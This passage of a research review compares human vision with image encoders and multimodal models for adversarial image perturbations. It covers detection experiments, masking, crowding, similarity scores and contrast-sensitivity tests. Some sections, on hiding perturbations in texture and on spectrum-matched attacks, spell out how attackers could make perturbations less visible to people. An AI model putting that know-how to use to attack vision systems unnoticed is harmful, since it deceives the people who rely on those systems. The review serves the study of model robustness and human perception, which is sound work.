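The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, on the usual assumption that people's impressions vary equally for clean and perturbed images. The d′ value at 16/255 rests on very few false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent instead of 2 would lower it to about 1.5. Even so, participants could see the perturbations at both budgets but were reluctant to call an image perturbed. With the same sensitivity at 16/255 and no such reluctance, they would have identified about 82 per cent of the perturbed images and wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the clean ones.

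The bird survey probably pushed people the other way, towards calling images perturbed, because four fifths of its images were. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate but do not combine it with the hit rates. With a hit rate of 80 per cent, d′ would be 0.88 if people also called 48 per cent of the clean birds perturbed, but 1.85 if they called 16 per cent of them perturbed. Their participants also had the advantage of having seen labelled examples, and they could compare an image with other versions of the same bird that they remembered.

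A second test of M-Attack-V2 compared it with three other attacks. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, all with ε = 16/255, and selected the 20 that looked most perturbed. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all of them were. Participants selected 84 per cent of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54 per cent from SSA-CWA, 32 per cent from M-Attack-V2 and 30 per cent from its predecessor, M-Attack. These figures only rank the attacks, since four equally visible attacks would each have scored 50 per cent, however visible they were. All four attacks had the same ε, so ε does not determine visibility. The average size of the change does not determine it either, since people selected far fewer images from SSA-CWA than from AnyAttack even though SSA-CWA changed pixels slightly more, by an average of 6.0 per cent of their range against 5.4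 per cent.

### Comparison with the original

Perturbations are easier to detect when the original is shown alongside, because viewers can look for any difference instead of judging whether a single image looks like a normal photograph. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, showed 18 people such pairs in a laboratory with controlled lighting and mid-grey walls. The pairs came from 12 photographs and 360 perturbed versions, made with six attacks at five strengths each. The observers knew that the original was always on the left and the perturbed version on the right. They sat at a distance of about seven times the picture's height, which is 37 pixels per degree of visual angle if "picture" means the 299-pixel photograph.

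The observers rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Average ratings covered the whole scale. A cluster between 4.5 and 5 came mainly from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will alter the label. The ratings indicate how conspicuous a perturbation is, but they combine whether observers could see it with how much it bothered them. A 4, for example, means "perceptible, but not annoying". The study also could not measure a false-alarm rate, because every pair contained a perturbed image. An observer who knows that the right-hand picture is altered may report a faint difference without seeing one.

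Forced choice avoids both problems. If observers must say which of two images is perturbed, and its position varies at random, caution can't affect the score. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) instead adds a "Cannot tell" button to a test of which object people recognise in degraded images, so that lucky guesses do not count as recognition. However, cautious people will press the button more often than bold ones, and researchers can already correct for luck using known guessing rates.

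The same test shows how much magnification matters, because it enlarges images of 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 on the screen. At 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, the finest stripes in the enlarged image have 3.75 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity. A viewer who can zoom in freely has the same advantage with any photograph.

### Perturbations hidden in texture and colour

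Some researchers have used masking to make perturbations harder to see. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, restricted an attack to the complex parts of each photograph. For every pixel, they sorted the grey values of its neighbours into bins and calculated the local entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is the share of neighbours in bin i. Entropy is zero where all the neighbours fall in one bin, as in a perfectly flat sky, and high where their values are spread out, as in foliage. The attack changed only pixels with an entropy above 4.2.

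The study compared this hidden attack with a standard one that could change every pixel. Both attacks ran until a classifier was 99 per cent confident in the wrong label, with no effective limit on ε. Thirty-five people saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and judged whether the two images were identical or different. A third of the pairs showed the original twice, a third showed it beside a version altered by the standard attack, and a third showed it beside a version altered by the hidden attack.

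People almost always recognised identical pairs. On average they called fewer than half of the standard pairs identical, but more than half of the hidden ones. Texture therefore conceals adversarial perturbations, as pattern masking predicts, even though the hidden attack could alter fewer pixels and so had to change each one more. Göpfert and colleagues' own statistics show that people still called hidden pairs identical significantly less often than truly identical pairs, which contradicts their claim that people did not perceive the hidden versions as different from the originals.

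Entropy is also a crude measure of masking because it doesn't reflect whether the texture has the same spatial frequency or orientation as the perturbation. A strong edge also raises the entropy of nearby pixels in smooth areas, which may be why the remaining traces were most noticeable around edges.

Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, added a rule about colour. They changed a pixel only if it stood out from its neighbours and the attack would move its red, green and blue values in the same direction, which alters brightness while keeping the hue roughly constant. In some images this removed the coloured speckle that a standard attack leaves in smooth areas. Images with little texture looked worse, because the attack had to make large changes to the few pixels it could use. The researchers were the only observers and worked with 100 images of 32 by 32 pixels,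 so their results are examples rather than measured detection rates.

They had first tried the opposite, changing colour while holding brightness roughly constant, because people are less sensitive to colour differences. This made the speckle more noticeable, possibly because of the size of the images. When a 32-pixel image is large enough to view comfortably, even its finest detail looks coarse, and people see coarse colour differences well.

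An attacker could also give the perturbation the same frequency spectrum as the photograph. The shortcut for estimating masking suggests that an exact match would not hide it best. Suppose that the photograph has contrast m in some frequency band and the perturbation has a fixed fraction k of that. Dividing the perturbation's contrast by its masked threshold gives

$$\frac{k\,m}{t_0\,(m/t_0)^{s}} = k\left(\frac{m}{t_0}\right)^{1-s}$$

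where t₀ is the threshold on a plain background and s is about 0.6 or 0.7. The ratio is largest where the photograph's contrast is furthest above threshold, so the perturbation would become visible there first. To be equally hard to see in every band, its contrast would have to grow more slowly, as m to the power s. This is a prediction from experiments with gratings and has yet to face observers looking at real attacks.

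### Attacks with no pixel budget

Unrestricted attacks do not limit ε. They might recolour a wall or redraw the picture with an image generator, and they depend on the result looking natural. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard way to test this, with checks for colour vision and attention, but had no results yet. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) then collected ratings from 346 people for six attacks. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw one image at a time, on their own computers, and did not necessarily see the original of an altered image.

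Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because a study can fail to find a difference between two sets of ratings just by being too small. An attack passes this test only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than 0.2 points. All six attacks failed, with gaps ranging from 1.1 points for AdvPP, a method that uses an image generator, to 2.7 points for Natural Color Fool, a recolouring method. Part of the reason may be that the attacks targeted a classifier trained to resist perturbations up to 4/255, so fooling it took larger changes.

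The ratings of the real photographs also varied with the attack, averaging between 0.9 and 1.0 alongside the four more obvious attacks but 0.7 and 0.6 alongside the two most convincing ones. People who cannot easily spot the fakes begin to doubt the real images, so a rating of altered images means little without the rating of real ones from the same session.

### Similarity scores in place of observers

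Testing people takes time and money, and many papers use a formula to compare the altered image with the original. The simplest measure is ε itself. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the root-mean-square (RMS) change in pixel values in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS change}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two images and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS compares the features a neural network computes from each image, and a lower value means the images are more similar. *VisInject* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on multimodal models, records the budget and PSNR as its "perceptual-stealth measurements".

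When Fezza and colleagues compared 18 such measures with their observers' ratings, the largest pixel change had the lowest correlation, 0.52. SSIM reached 0.94, PSNR 0.96 and MAD, the best measure, 0.98. They did not test LPIPS. The perturbations ranged from imperceptible to very annoying, and almost any sensible measure can rank such a wide range, so the high correlations are limited evidence of a measure's quality. They also do not show the PSNR at which people start to notice a perturbation.

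The measures did much worse on unrestricted attacks. Fazlija and colleagues combined several of them into an overall score that ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found its images the least convincing. For single images, even the measure that agreed best with people seldom had a correlation above 0.3. Some disagreement is expected because the measures compare an image with its original, while participants judged whether it looked real. GPT-4o was not a dependable substitute for human judges either. Its average rating of AdvPP's images was on the "real" side of the scale, while people's was on the "modified" side.

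*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its perturbations with harmless edits. Measured by LPIPS and SSIM, they changed the image about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing it, and more than saving it again as a high-quality JPEG. The paper calls them "small, but not strictly imperceptible". However, changes with equal scores may not be equally visible. A tiny crop shifts every edge slightly, which people rarely notice, while noise with the same score may stand out in a clear sky.

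### An SSIM of 0.990

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, describe an image perturbed at 16/255 as "visually indistinguishable" from the original and report an SSIM of 0.990 and a PSNR of 28.2 decibels. That PSNR corresponds to an RMS change of 9.9 on the 0 to 255 scale.

A grating with the same RMS change would move pixel values up and down by 14, and its contrast on mid-grey would be about 23 per cent. This is 46 times the threshold assumed earlier for 4 cycles per degree and slightly above the threshold assumed for 30 cycles per degree. Random speckle has only about 2 per cent of its energy in the octave around 4 cycles per degree, but its strength in that band would still be about seven times that of a grating at threshold, or five times if red, green and blue varied independently.

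Strong texture can raise detection thresholds by a factor of 5 to 13, so the perturbation may well be invisible in gravel or foliage. But Li and colleagues note that their perturbation covers the whole image fairly evenly, including any smooth areas, where a careful viewer who has the original for comparison should see it. This is consistent with tests of M-Attack-V2, in which people told perturbed images from clean ones at 16/255, and even at 8/255, without seeing the originals.

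The high SSIM comes from the way the index treats contrast. For a perturbation that is unrelated to the photograph and leaves its average brightness alone, SSIM is approximately

$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{2\sigma_x^2 + C}{2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2 + C}$$

Here σ_x is the standard deviation of the photograph's pixel values, σ_n is the RMS change, and C is a constant, usually about 58.5. The perturbation lowers the score less when the photograph varies more. This resembles masking only if σ_x is measured immediately around the perturbation, so SSIM is normally calculated in small windows and then averaged.

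The published values for all three budgets fit this formula if σ_x is about 70, which is plausible for a whole photograph but far too high for most small windows. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have treated the entire image as one window, though they do not say so when they describe the scores. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for a smooth patch with a standard deviation of 5.

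| Budget ε | PSNR | RMS change | Published SSIM | Estimated SSIM in a smooth patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 34.2 dB | 5.0 | 0.998 | 0.81 |
| 16/255 | 28.2 dB | 9.9 | 0.990 | 0.52 |
| 32/255 | 22.5 dB | 19.2 | 0.963 | 0.23 |

A score for the whole image can therefore stay near 1 while the sky is plainly speckled.

### Perturbations that people selected as invisible

In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked models that predict how people would rate a picture's quality, and let people decide which perturbations were small enough to go unnoticed. Such an attack is a fair test only if people see no change, because visible speckles make a photograph worse and a model is right to lower its rating.

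The researchers searched for an image x that maximised

$$-D(x, x_0) + \lambda\,\big(f(x) - f(x_0)\big)^2$$

where x₀ is the original, D is a similarity measure such as SSIM or LPIPS, and f(x) is the quality that the model predicts. For f(x₀) they used people's actual rating of the original. A larger λ gives more weight to misleading the model and generally makes the perturbation easier to see. The researchers produced a series of images with different values of λ and stored them as ordinary 24-bit files. They then showed people each one with the original and asked whether the two looked identical. From the images that people failed to distinguish 75 per cent of the time, they kept the one that changed the model's prediction most.

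This worked against all four models tested, one built on hand-designed image statistics and three that learned from data. The models are meant to reproduce human judgements of quality, yet their predictions changed in response to differences that people mostly missed. This is evidence that a perturbation can be very hard to see and still change a model's output, and it is better evidence than any similarity score. However, the output here was a quality rating rather than the name of an object.

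The evidence shows at most that the perturbations are very hard to see, because the 75 per cent rule accepts an image even if people call it different on a quarter of trials. If the same people called only 5 per cent of identical pairs different, the same calculation as before would give a d′ of about 1. That is well above chance, and about as well as people did with M-Attack-V2 at 8/255.

The perturbations that fooled one quality model did not fool the others. Zhang, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that each model has its own flaws. But they optimised each perturbation on a single model without trying to make it fool others, and the models differed greatly in design.

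## What crowding predicts outside central vision

In the detection experiments described so far, people could look straight at any part of the picture. But at any moment, most of a picture falls outside the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The fovea takes in about 1.7 degrees, which is roughly a thumbnail at arm's length and less than 5 per cent of a 15-inch laptop screen (Brown, DuTell and colleagues, 2021, *Efficient Dataflow Modeling of Peripheral Encoding in the Human Visual System*). Peripheral vision, which covers the rest, is somewhat less sharp, but its main weakness is crowding.

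### A letter among flankers

*A summary-statistic representation in peripheral vision explains visual crowding* (Balas, Nakano and Rosenholtz, 2009) illustrates crowding with a cross that has a lone letter G to its left and a G between other letters, called flankers, to its right. Someone looking at the cross can easily read the lone G but not the crowded one. Blur does not explain the difference because, as Brown and colleagues point out, enough blur to make the crowded G unreadable would do the same to the lone G. The crowded letters look sharp, but their strokes and curves seem jumbled together.

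Flankers interfere only if they are close enough. The distance at which they stop doing so, measured from centre to centre, is the critical spacing s. Bouma's rule, named after the vision scientist Herman Bouma, relates it to eccentricity φ, the target's distance from the centre of gaze:

$$s \approx b\,\varphi, \qquad b \approx 0.5$$

A letter 10 degrees from the centre of gaze would be hard to identify with flankers within about 5 degrees of it, or 5 centimetres on a screen 57 centimetres away.

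One half is a high value for b. Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, found that a straight-line relation between critical spacing and eccentricity explained 82 per cent of the variation in their measurements. For letters to the right of the centre of gaze, they estimated b at 0.24 from their own data and 0.35 from Bouma's 1970 data, after correcting for differences in method. These values would give a critical spacing of 2.4 to 3.5 degrees at an eccentricity of 10 degrees.

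Unlike pattern masking, crowding leaves detection intact. According to *Perceptual integration and attention in human extrastriate cortex*, viewers fail to identify a crowded letter because the visual system detects features correctly but then combines them over too large an area.

Crowding also acts over much longer distances than masking. Most masking at 4 cycles per degree comes from within a third of a degree, while crowding at 10 degrees from the centre of gaze extends at least seven times as far. Texture too distant to hide a perturbation could therefore still stop people from identifying what the perturbation shows.

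### Summary statistics

Balas and colleagues propose that peripheral vision keeps only summary statistics of each local region. These are averages and correlations that record which features the region contains but not exactly where they are. *Demystifying visual awareness* explains the calculation in two steps. The model first applies filters that respond to edges and bars of different orientations and sizes, much as cells in V1 do. It then multiplies the responses of pairs of filters at each point and averages the products over a region A. In simplified form,

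$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} r_i(x)\,r_j(x)$$

where r_i(x) is the response of filter i at point x, and |A| is the number of points in the region. If i and j are the same filter, the result measures how strongly its preferred pattern is present. If they differ, it measures how often two features occur together. These pooling regions grow with eccentricity, so the description becomes less precise further from the centre of gaze.

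To test the idea, Balas and colleagues asked three people to identify crowded letters 14 degrees from the centre of gaze. The researchers also generated images that had roughly the same statistics as the crowded displays but were otherwise random. Six other people looked straight at these images, for as long as they liked, and judged which letter had been in each original. If the statistics capture what peripheral vision keeps, the same displays should be hard for both groups. Across nine kinds of display, the second group's accuracy explained 65 per cent of the variation in the first group's.

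The theory also implies that two different images that share these statistics should look the same in peripheral vision. Vision scientists call such images metamers. A 2011 model applied the calculation across the whole field of view, using overlapping regions whose diameter is a fixed fraction of their eccentricity. People could not tell apart two synthetic images with matching statistics when this fraction was about one half, close to Bouma's value.

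But Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) object in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* that the people in that experiment never saw the original photographs. Two patches of random noise are hard to tell apart even though neither looks like the photograph whose brightness and contrast it matches. When Wallis and colleagues included the originals, their eight observers easily distinguished them from synthetic images made with a fraction of one half. To make the two indistinguishable, the fraction had to fall to about 0.36 for pictures dominated by texture, such as grass or gravel, and to about 0.22 for scenes with buildings, faces or text.

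In a second experiment, they scrambled a circular patch centred 6 degrees from the centre of gaze while roughly preserving its texture. Four observers had trouble noticing the scrambling in a textured area, even when the patch had a radius of nearly 5 degrees. In areas with distinct objects or long edges, they readily noticed all but the smallest scrambled patches.

These results are evidence against the claim that pooled statistics determine how a scene looks. They are weaker evidence against the claim that such statistics limit which objects people can identify, and Wallis and colleagues accept that considerable evidence supports this second claim.

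### Predictions for perturbations

Under the pooling account, if a perturbation away from the centre of gaze preserves the local statistics, people should not notice it until they look straight at it. If it changes the statistics enough, they may notice an odd texture but be unable to identify any object in it.

Whether a perturbation preserves the statistics depends partly on the photograph. Let r be a filter's response to the photograph and n its response to the perturbation. With bars for averages over a pooling region, the energy in the perturbed image is

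$$\overline{(r+n)^2} = \overline{r^2} + \overline{n^2} + 2\,\overline{r\,n}$$

If the perturbation is unrelated to the photograph, the last term is close to zero and the energy rises. A perturbation with 2 per cent contrast raises the energy by only 1 per cent in a frequency band where gravel has 20 per cent contrast. Where a sky has 1 per cent contrast, the same perturbation multiplies the energy by five.

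An attacker could keep the energy constant by making the last term negative, so that the perturbation removes as much existing detail as it adds. Shifting some leaves slightly would do this, but a perfectly smooth sky has no detail to remove. An attacker can therefore realistically aim to preserve the statistics in foliage but not in clear sky. In clear sky, a viewer may notice the perturbation without looking straight at it if its contrast is above the peripheral threshold.

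The first prediction is the more doubtful one. The results with scrambled patches suggest that it holds for grass or gravel but may fail where a perturbation breaks up lettering or a long edge. The patches also changed the image far more than a budget of 8/255 allows, so a perturbation within that budget could go unnoticed even where the patches were noticed.

The second prediction is that clutter makes a perturbation harder to recognise outside central vision. Balas and colleagues note that pooled statistics can be enough to identify a simple shape with nothing around it. A faint cat outline alone in the sky might therefore be recognisable from the corner of the eye, while the same outline among branches would not be. A perturbation that covers the whole image can also create clutter itself, because its features crowd one another.

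No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction with adversarial images. A test would present original and perturbed photographs at several eccentricities and measure both detection and identification. It would also need to track participants' gaze. Kurzawski and colleagues found an average b at 5 degrees of 0.12 when they did not monitor gaze and 0.20 when they did. They attribute the lower value to participants peeking at where they expected the letters to appear.

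### Images matched to an adversarially trained network

The closest experiment used synthetic images instead of attacks. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) asked whether a network that resists perturbations discards the same information as peripheral vision. Their network was adversarially trained, meaning it learned from images perturbed to fool it.

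One set of images, the robust images, started as random noise that was adjusted until the network's features, taken from its second-to-last layer, matched those of a photograph. A second set, the standard images, was made the same way with an ordinarily trained network. A third set, called texforms, came from a pooling model of peripheral vision.

Twelve students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while images about 6.7 degrees wide appeared to the side for a tenth of a second. In one task, they saw three images in turn and picked the odd one out, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. In the other, they saw an image at the centre of gaze and then chose which of two images in the periphery matched it. Both tasks included comparisons with the original photographs, which avoids the main weakness of the 2011 metamer experiment.

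At every eccentricity tested, people distinguished the standard images from the photographs almost perfectly. They distinguished the robust images from the photographs above chance at 5 degrees, but their performance fell as eccentricity increased and approached chance slightly beyond 30 degrees. Performance on texforms declined similarly. Harrington and Deza conclude that adversarially trained networks capture aspects of peripheral processing that ordinary networks do not.

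The comparison with standard images is weak evidence for this. Those images look nothing like the photographs, so people could tell them apart at any eccentricity, and performance was too high throughout to show a decline. Almost any moderate distortion should become harder to see further from the centre of gaze. The match with texforms is more informative, but the researchers had set the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust images, according to a similarity measure that tolerates changes in texture. This made similar results more likely but did not guarantee that performance would decline at the same rate.

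The experiment does not show what people would notice in an adversarial image, either. The robust images look quite different from the photographs when viewed directly, whereas a typical attack changes an image only slightly. The tasks also required people to tell images apart rather than name the objects in them.

Harrington and Deza conjecture that peripheral processing may help make people resistant to perturbations by affecting what they learn. People see the same objects both directly and from the corner of the eye, and may therefore learn features that survive peripheral distortion. Hiding the perturbations in peripheral vision would not be enough to explain the resistance, because people who look straight at a perturbed dog still see a dog. Harrington and Deza's experiment did not test the conjecture.

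### Even sampling and foveated networks

A typical vision encoder divides an image into patches of equal size, so it receives a perturbation in a corner in as much detail as one in the middle. For a person viewing a screen with 60 pixels per degree, the critical spacing 10 degrees from the centre of gaze is 144 to 300 pixels for b from 0.24 to 0.5, or the width of about 9 to 19 patches of 16 pixels each. Fine details that crowding would jumble for the viewer can therefore reach the encoder with their positions intact.

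Clutter can still impair recognition in networks that sample the image evenly. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and then placed other characters, called flankers, nearby. Accuracy fell as the flankers came closer or became more numerous, as it does in people. But in the evenly sampled networks, accuracy did not depend on how far the digit was from the centre of the image, so Bouma's rule did not apply to them. Training on cluttered images helped only when the test images had a similar arrangement. Volokitin and colleagues also built a network that sampled the centre more finely than the edges. Trained only on isolated digits, it could recognise a digit among flankers near the centre, which the evenly sampled networks could not.

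That experiment tested the effects of clutter rather than attacks. An earlier study, *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), found that perturbations had less effect on an image classifier when it used foveation, which gives the network more detail in one part of an image than elsewhere. The paper's explanation is that networks learn to recognise objects despite changes such as shifts and rescaling, but the same changes make the perturbations less effective. This benefit does not require anything like crowding, and it may disappear if the attacker accounts for foveation when optimising the perturbation. The attack by Elsayed and colleagues succeeded even though their networks had an artificial retina.

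Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, later went beyond blur by training networks on scenes whose outer parts were scrambled into texture, as the pooling account suggests happens in peripheral vision. These networks classified scenes about as accurately as networks given nearly undistorted input, and better than networks given blurred images with a comparable loss of information. They also coped better when part of the scene was covered, but this doesn't show that they would resist an optimised perturbation. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) addresses such attacks directly and argues that foveated training helps against them.

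Research has since moved to transformers, the type of network behind most current vision encoders. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) aims to improve robustness and reduce computation. *FAVE* (2026) mainly targets efficiency and fine detail. It encodes a region that another component has selected without resizing it to a fixed resolution, so the number of patches grows with the region's size. Such a system could ignore a perturbation outside the selected region, but one inside it would still reach the encoder in detail. There appears to be no published test of whether foveated input makes multimodal models harder to attack.

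## Whether models share human limits on contrast

Unlike human vision, an encoder that samples the whole image evenly does not lose detail towards the edges, but it could still share human limits on faint contrast. If it did, a perturbation too faint for people to see would usually be too faint for the encoder to detect. Researchers have tested this by comparing an encoder's features for different images and by asking multimodal models what they see.

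### Contrast in an encoder's features

Cai and colleagues gave encoders the image pairs that a person would see in a threshold experiment, such as a faint grating and a plain grey field. Each image was 224 pixels square, or 3.7 degrees wide at their assumed 60 pixels per degree. They took the angle between the two lists of features, F_T for the test image and F_R for the reference, as the difference that the encoder registers:

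$$S = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T \cdot F_R}{\lVert F_T\rVert\,\lVert F_R\rVert}\right)$$

S is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers tried other distance measures but kept the angle because it agreed best with human data. This choice slightly biases the comparison towards finding a resemblance.

An encoder always gives the same features for the same image, so it has no random variation to set a threshold. Cai and colleagues therefore checked whether S was the same at the human threshold across spatial frequencies. They multiplied the human threshold at each of 20 frequencies by ten factors between 0.5 and 2, and calculated S at each resulting contrast. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the factor and S. It approaches 1 if S depends only on how far the contrast is above or below the human threshold,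 whatever the frequency.

They scored the other detection and masking tests in the same way. The ninth test used patterns with contrast well above the detection threshold. At such contrasts, people see two gratings of equal contrast as about equally strong, even if one is much finer. The test measured how far each encoder departed from these human matches.

Two of the study's 45 models are included for comparison. One is the raw pixels with no encoder, and the other is ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure built on human contrast data. The table gives their scores alongside those of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the two families of encoders that most resembled people. DINOv2 encoders learn from images without captions, and OpenCLIP is a collection of CLIP-type encoders.

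| Test | Raw pixels | DINOv2 (8 encoders) | OpenCLIP (14 encoders) | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, grey gratings | 0.47 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.34–0.59 | 0.55 |
| Frequency, grey noise | 0.46 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.78 |
| Frequency, red–green | 0.52 | 0.41–0.53 | 0.30–0.48 | 0.75 |
| Frequency, yellow–violet | 0.66 | 0.43–0.80 | 0.27–0.73 | 0.93 |
| Luminance | 0.42 | 0.49–0.57 | 0.11–0.57 | 0.90 |
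| Size | 0.90 | 0.48–0.95 | 0.64–0.97 | 0.89 |
| Masking by a matching grating | 0.51 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.35–0.88 | 0.74 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.46–0.96 | 0.76 |
| Matching strong contrasts (error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.26–0.38 | 0.35–0.72 | 0.26 |

The raw pixels, which serve as a baseline, respond equally to all frequencies. They still scored 0.47 with grey gratings, because S rises with contrast at each frequency, and only 9 of the 43 encoders scored higher. Even ColorVideoVDP reached only 0.55, so this score does not separate human-like responses from others very well.

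In the plots of S against frequency and contrast, no encoder's curves followed the human contrast sensitivity function. DINOv2 responded most at intermediate frequencies, as people do, but OpenCLIP's responses were erratic. Encoders tended to be less sensitive than people to faint patterns, and for some, S was zero at most points near the human threshold. All the plotted encoders lost sensitivity in dark images faster than people do. Cai and colleagues suggest this may come from how sRGB files store dark tones.

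The models matched human vision more closely on masking. In the plots for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the contrast needed for a given S rose with the contrast of the mask at roughly the same rate as in humans. Cai and colleagues offer a plausible reason: natural images are full of patterns on top of other patterns but rarely contain barely visible patterns on a plain background, so an encoder gets far more practice with the former during training.

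For OpenCLIP, however, the match depends on the encoder. With a matching grating as the mask, two of the 14 encoders scored 0.88 and 0.77, while the other twelve scored between 0.35 and 0.55, about the same as raw pixels. All five encoders with OpenAI's original CLIP weights were in the lower group. The good scores for strong contrasts may not reflect anything the models learned, because raw pixels score almost as well as the best DINOv2 encoder. Any system that ignores frequency, trained or not, responds equally to equal contrasts.

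### Asking multimodal models whether they see a pattern

The language model may not use all the information in the encoder's features. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) treated the whole model as an observer. The researchers showed eight open multimodal models images of random noise, filtered to a narrow band of frequencies, and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" The images were 256 pixels square, and they assumed 64 pixels per degree of visual angle. Contrast ranged from zero to 80 per cent in 160 equal steps. They used 25 wordings of the question and ten noise images for each combination.

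For each frequency and wording, they fitted a Weibull curve to the proportion of "yes" answers at contrast c:

$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

Here α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. They defined the threshold as the contrast at which P reaches 50 per cent, which is α(ln 2)^{1/β}. They then averaged the resulting sensitivities over the wordings to get each model's CSF.

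Correlations with the human CSF, which measure similarity of shape, ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Model size did not consistently predict how human-like the curve was. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had the highest correlation of any model, and the 7-billion version had the lowest. The larger model correlated more strongly with the human curve in the InternVL2.5 family (0.84 against 0.69) but more weakly in InternVL3 (0.37 against 0.59).

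The root-mean-square error, which also reflects the height of the curve, ranged from 109.8 to 131.6 in units of sensitivity. For comparison, a threshold of 0.5 per cent is a sensitivity of 200. The two models whose curves had the most human-like shapes tied for the largest error, so their curves were at the wrong height. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones.

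The height is also difficult to measure with these images. The lowest contrast above zero was 0.5 per cent, which is close to the human threshold at the frequencies people see best. Rounding would distort or erase a pattern this faint unless the models received unrounded values, as in the tests by Cai and colleagues.

The models' answers changed with the wording of the question, most of all for the InternVL2.5 models, while LLaVA-1.5 was more stable. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a person might also give different answers to two of the questions, "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a composition on the image?", for the same faint speckle. Stable answers aren't necessarily a sign of good vision, since a model that always said "yes" would be perfectly stable.

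### Why yes/no answers are hard to interpret

As with people's detection rates, a model's proportion of "yes" answers depends partly on how readily it says "yes". Suppose that a pattern of contrast c produces internal evidence kc, plus variation from one noise image to the next with a standard deviation of 1. The model says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion λ. Then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi(kc - \lambda), \qquad c_{50} = \frac{\lambda}{k}$$

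where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and c₅₀ is the contrast that gives 50 per cent "yes" answers. This threshold is proportional to λ. A model with λ = 2 says "yes" to about 2 per cent of blank images, and one with λ = 0.5 to about 31 per cent. Their measured sensitivities would differ by a factor of four even if k, their real ability to register contrast, were the same. In a forced-choice experiment, the contrast for 76 per cent correct would be 1/k for both.

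The Weibull curve hides the difference because it always starts at zero, so it cannot account for "yes" answers to blank images. If λ is the same at every frequency, it changes the height of the CSF but not its shape, so the correlations are more trustworthy than the errors. But λ may vary with frequency, because a model could register fine speckle and still not classify it as a "pattern".

Two of the model families in the study have a known tendency to say "yes". *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" even when the correct answer was "no". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reduced the tendency by changing how much attention a model paid to its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. In one case, this changed the model's answer to "Does this image depict a normal scene?"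 from "yes" to "no", although its explanation described the scene as unconventional both before and after the change.

The usual remedy is to report the answering tendency separately from d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise individual animals, does this with

$$\text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

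where H and F are again the hit and false-alarm rates. A negative value means a preference for "yes". Hernández-Cámara and colleagues included images with zero contrast, so their data should allow the same correction.

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed four multimodal models two noise patches side by side, both centred on 4 cycles per degree with an average contrast of 28 per cent. They asked which patch had the higher contrast, rather than asking for a yes/no answer. The table is calculated from their fitted curves. The second column gives the difference in contrast needed to move a model from its point of indifference to choosing one side 75 per cent of the time.

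| Model | Difference needed (percentage points) | Choices of the right-hand patch at equal contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.4 | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.0 | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.9 | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9 | 16% |

Gemma 4 would nearly always choose the right-hand patch when the two had equal contrast, but it responded to smaller differences than Qwen2.5-VL or Gemma 3. For people, the masking formula with the illustrative constants used earlier gives a difference of about 3 percentage points. That formula describes gratings, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the two newer models distinguish strong contrasts at least as finely as people do.

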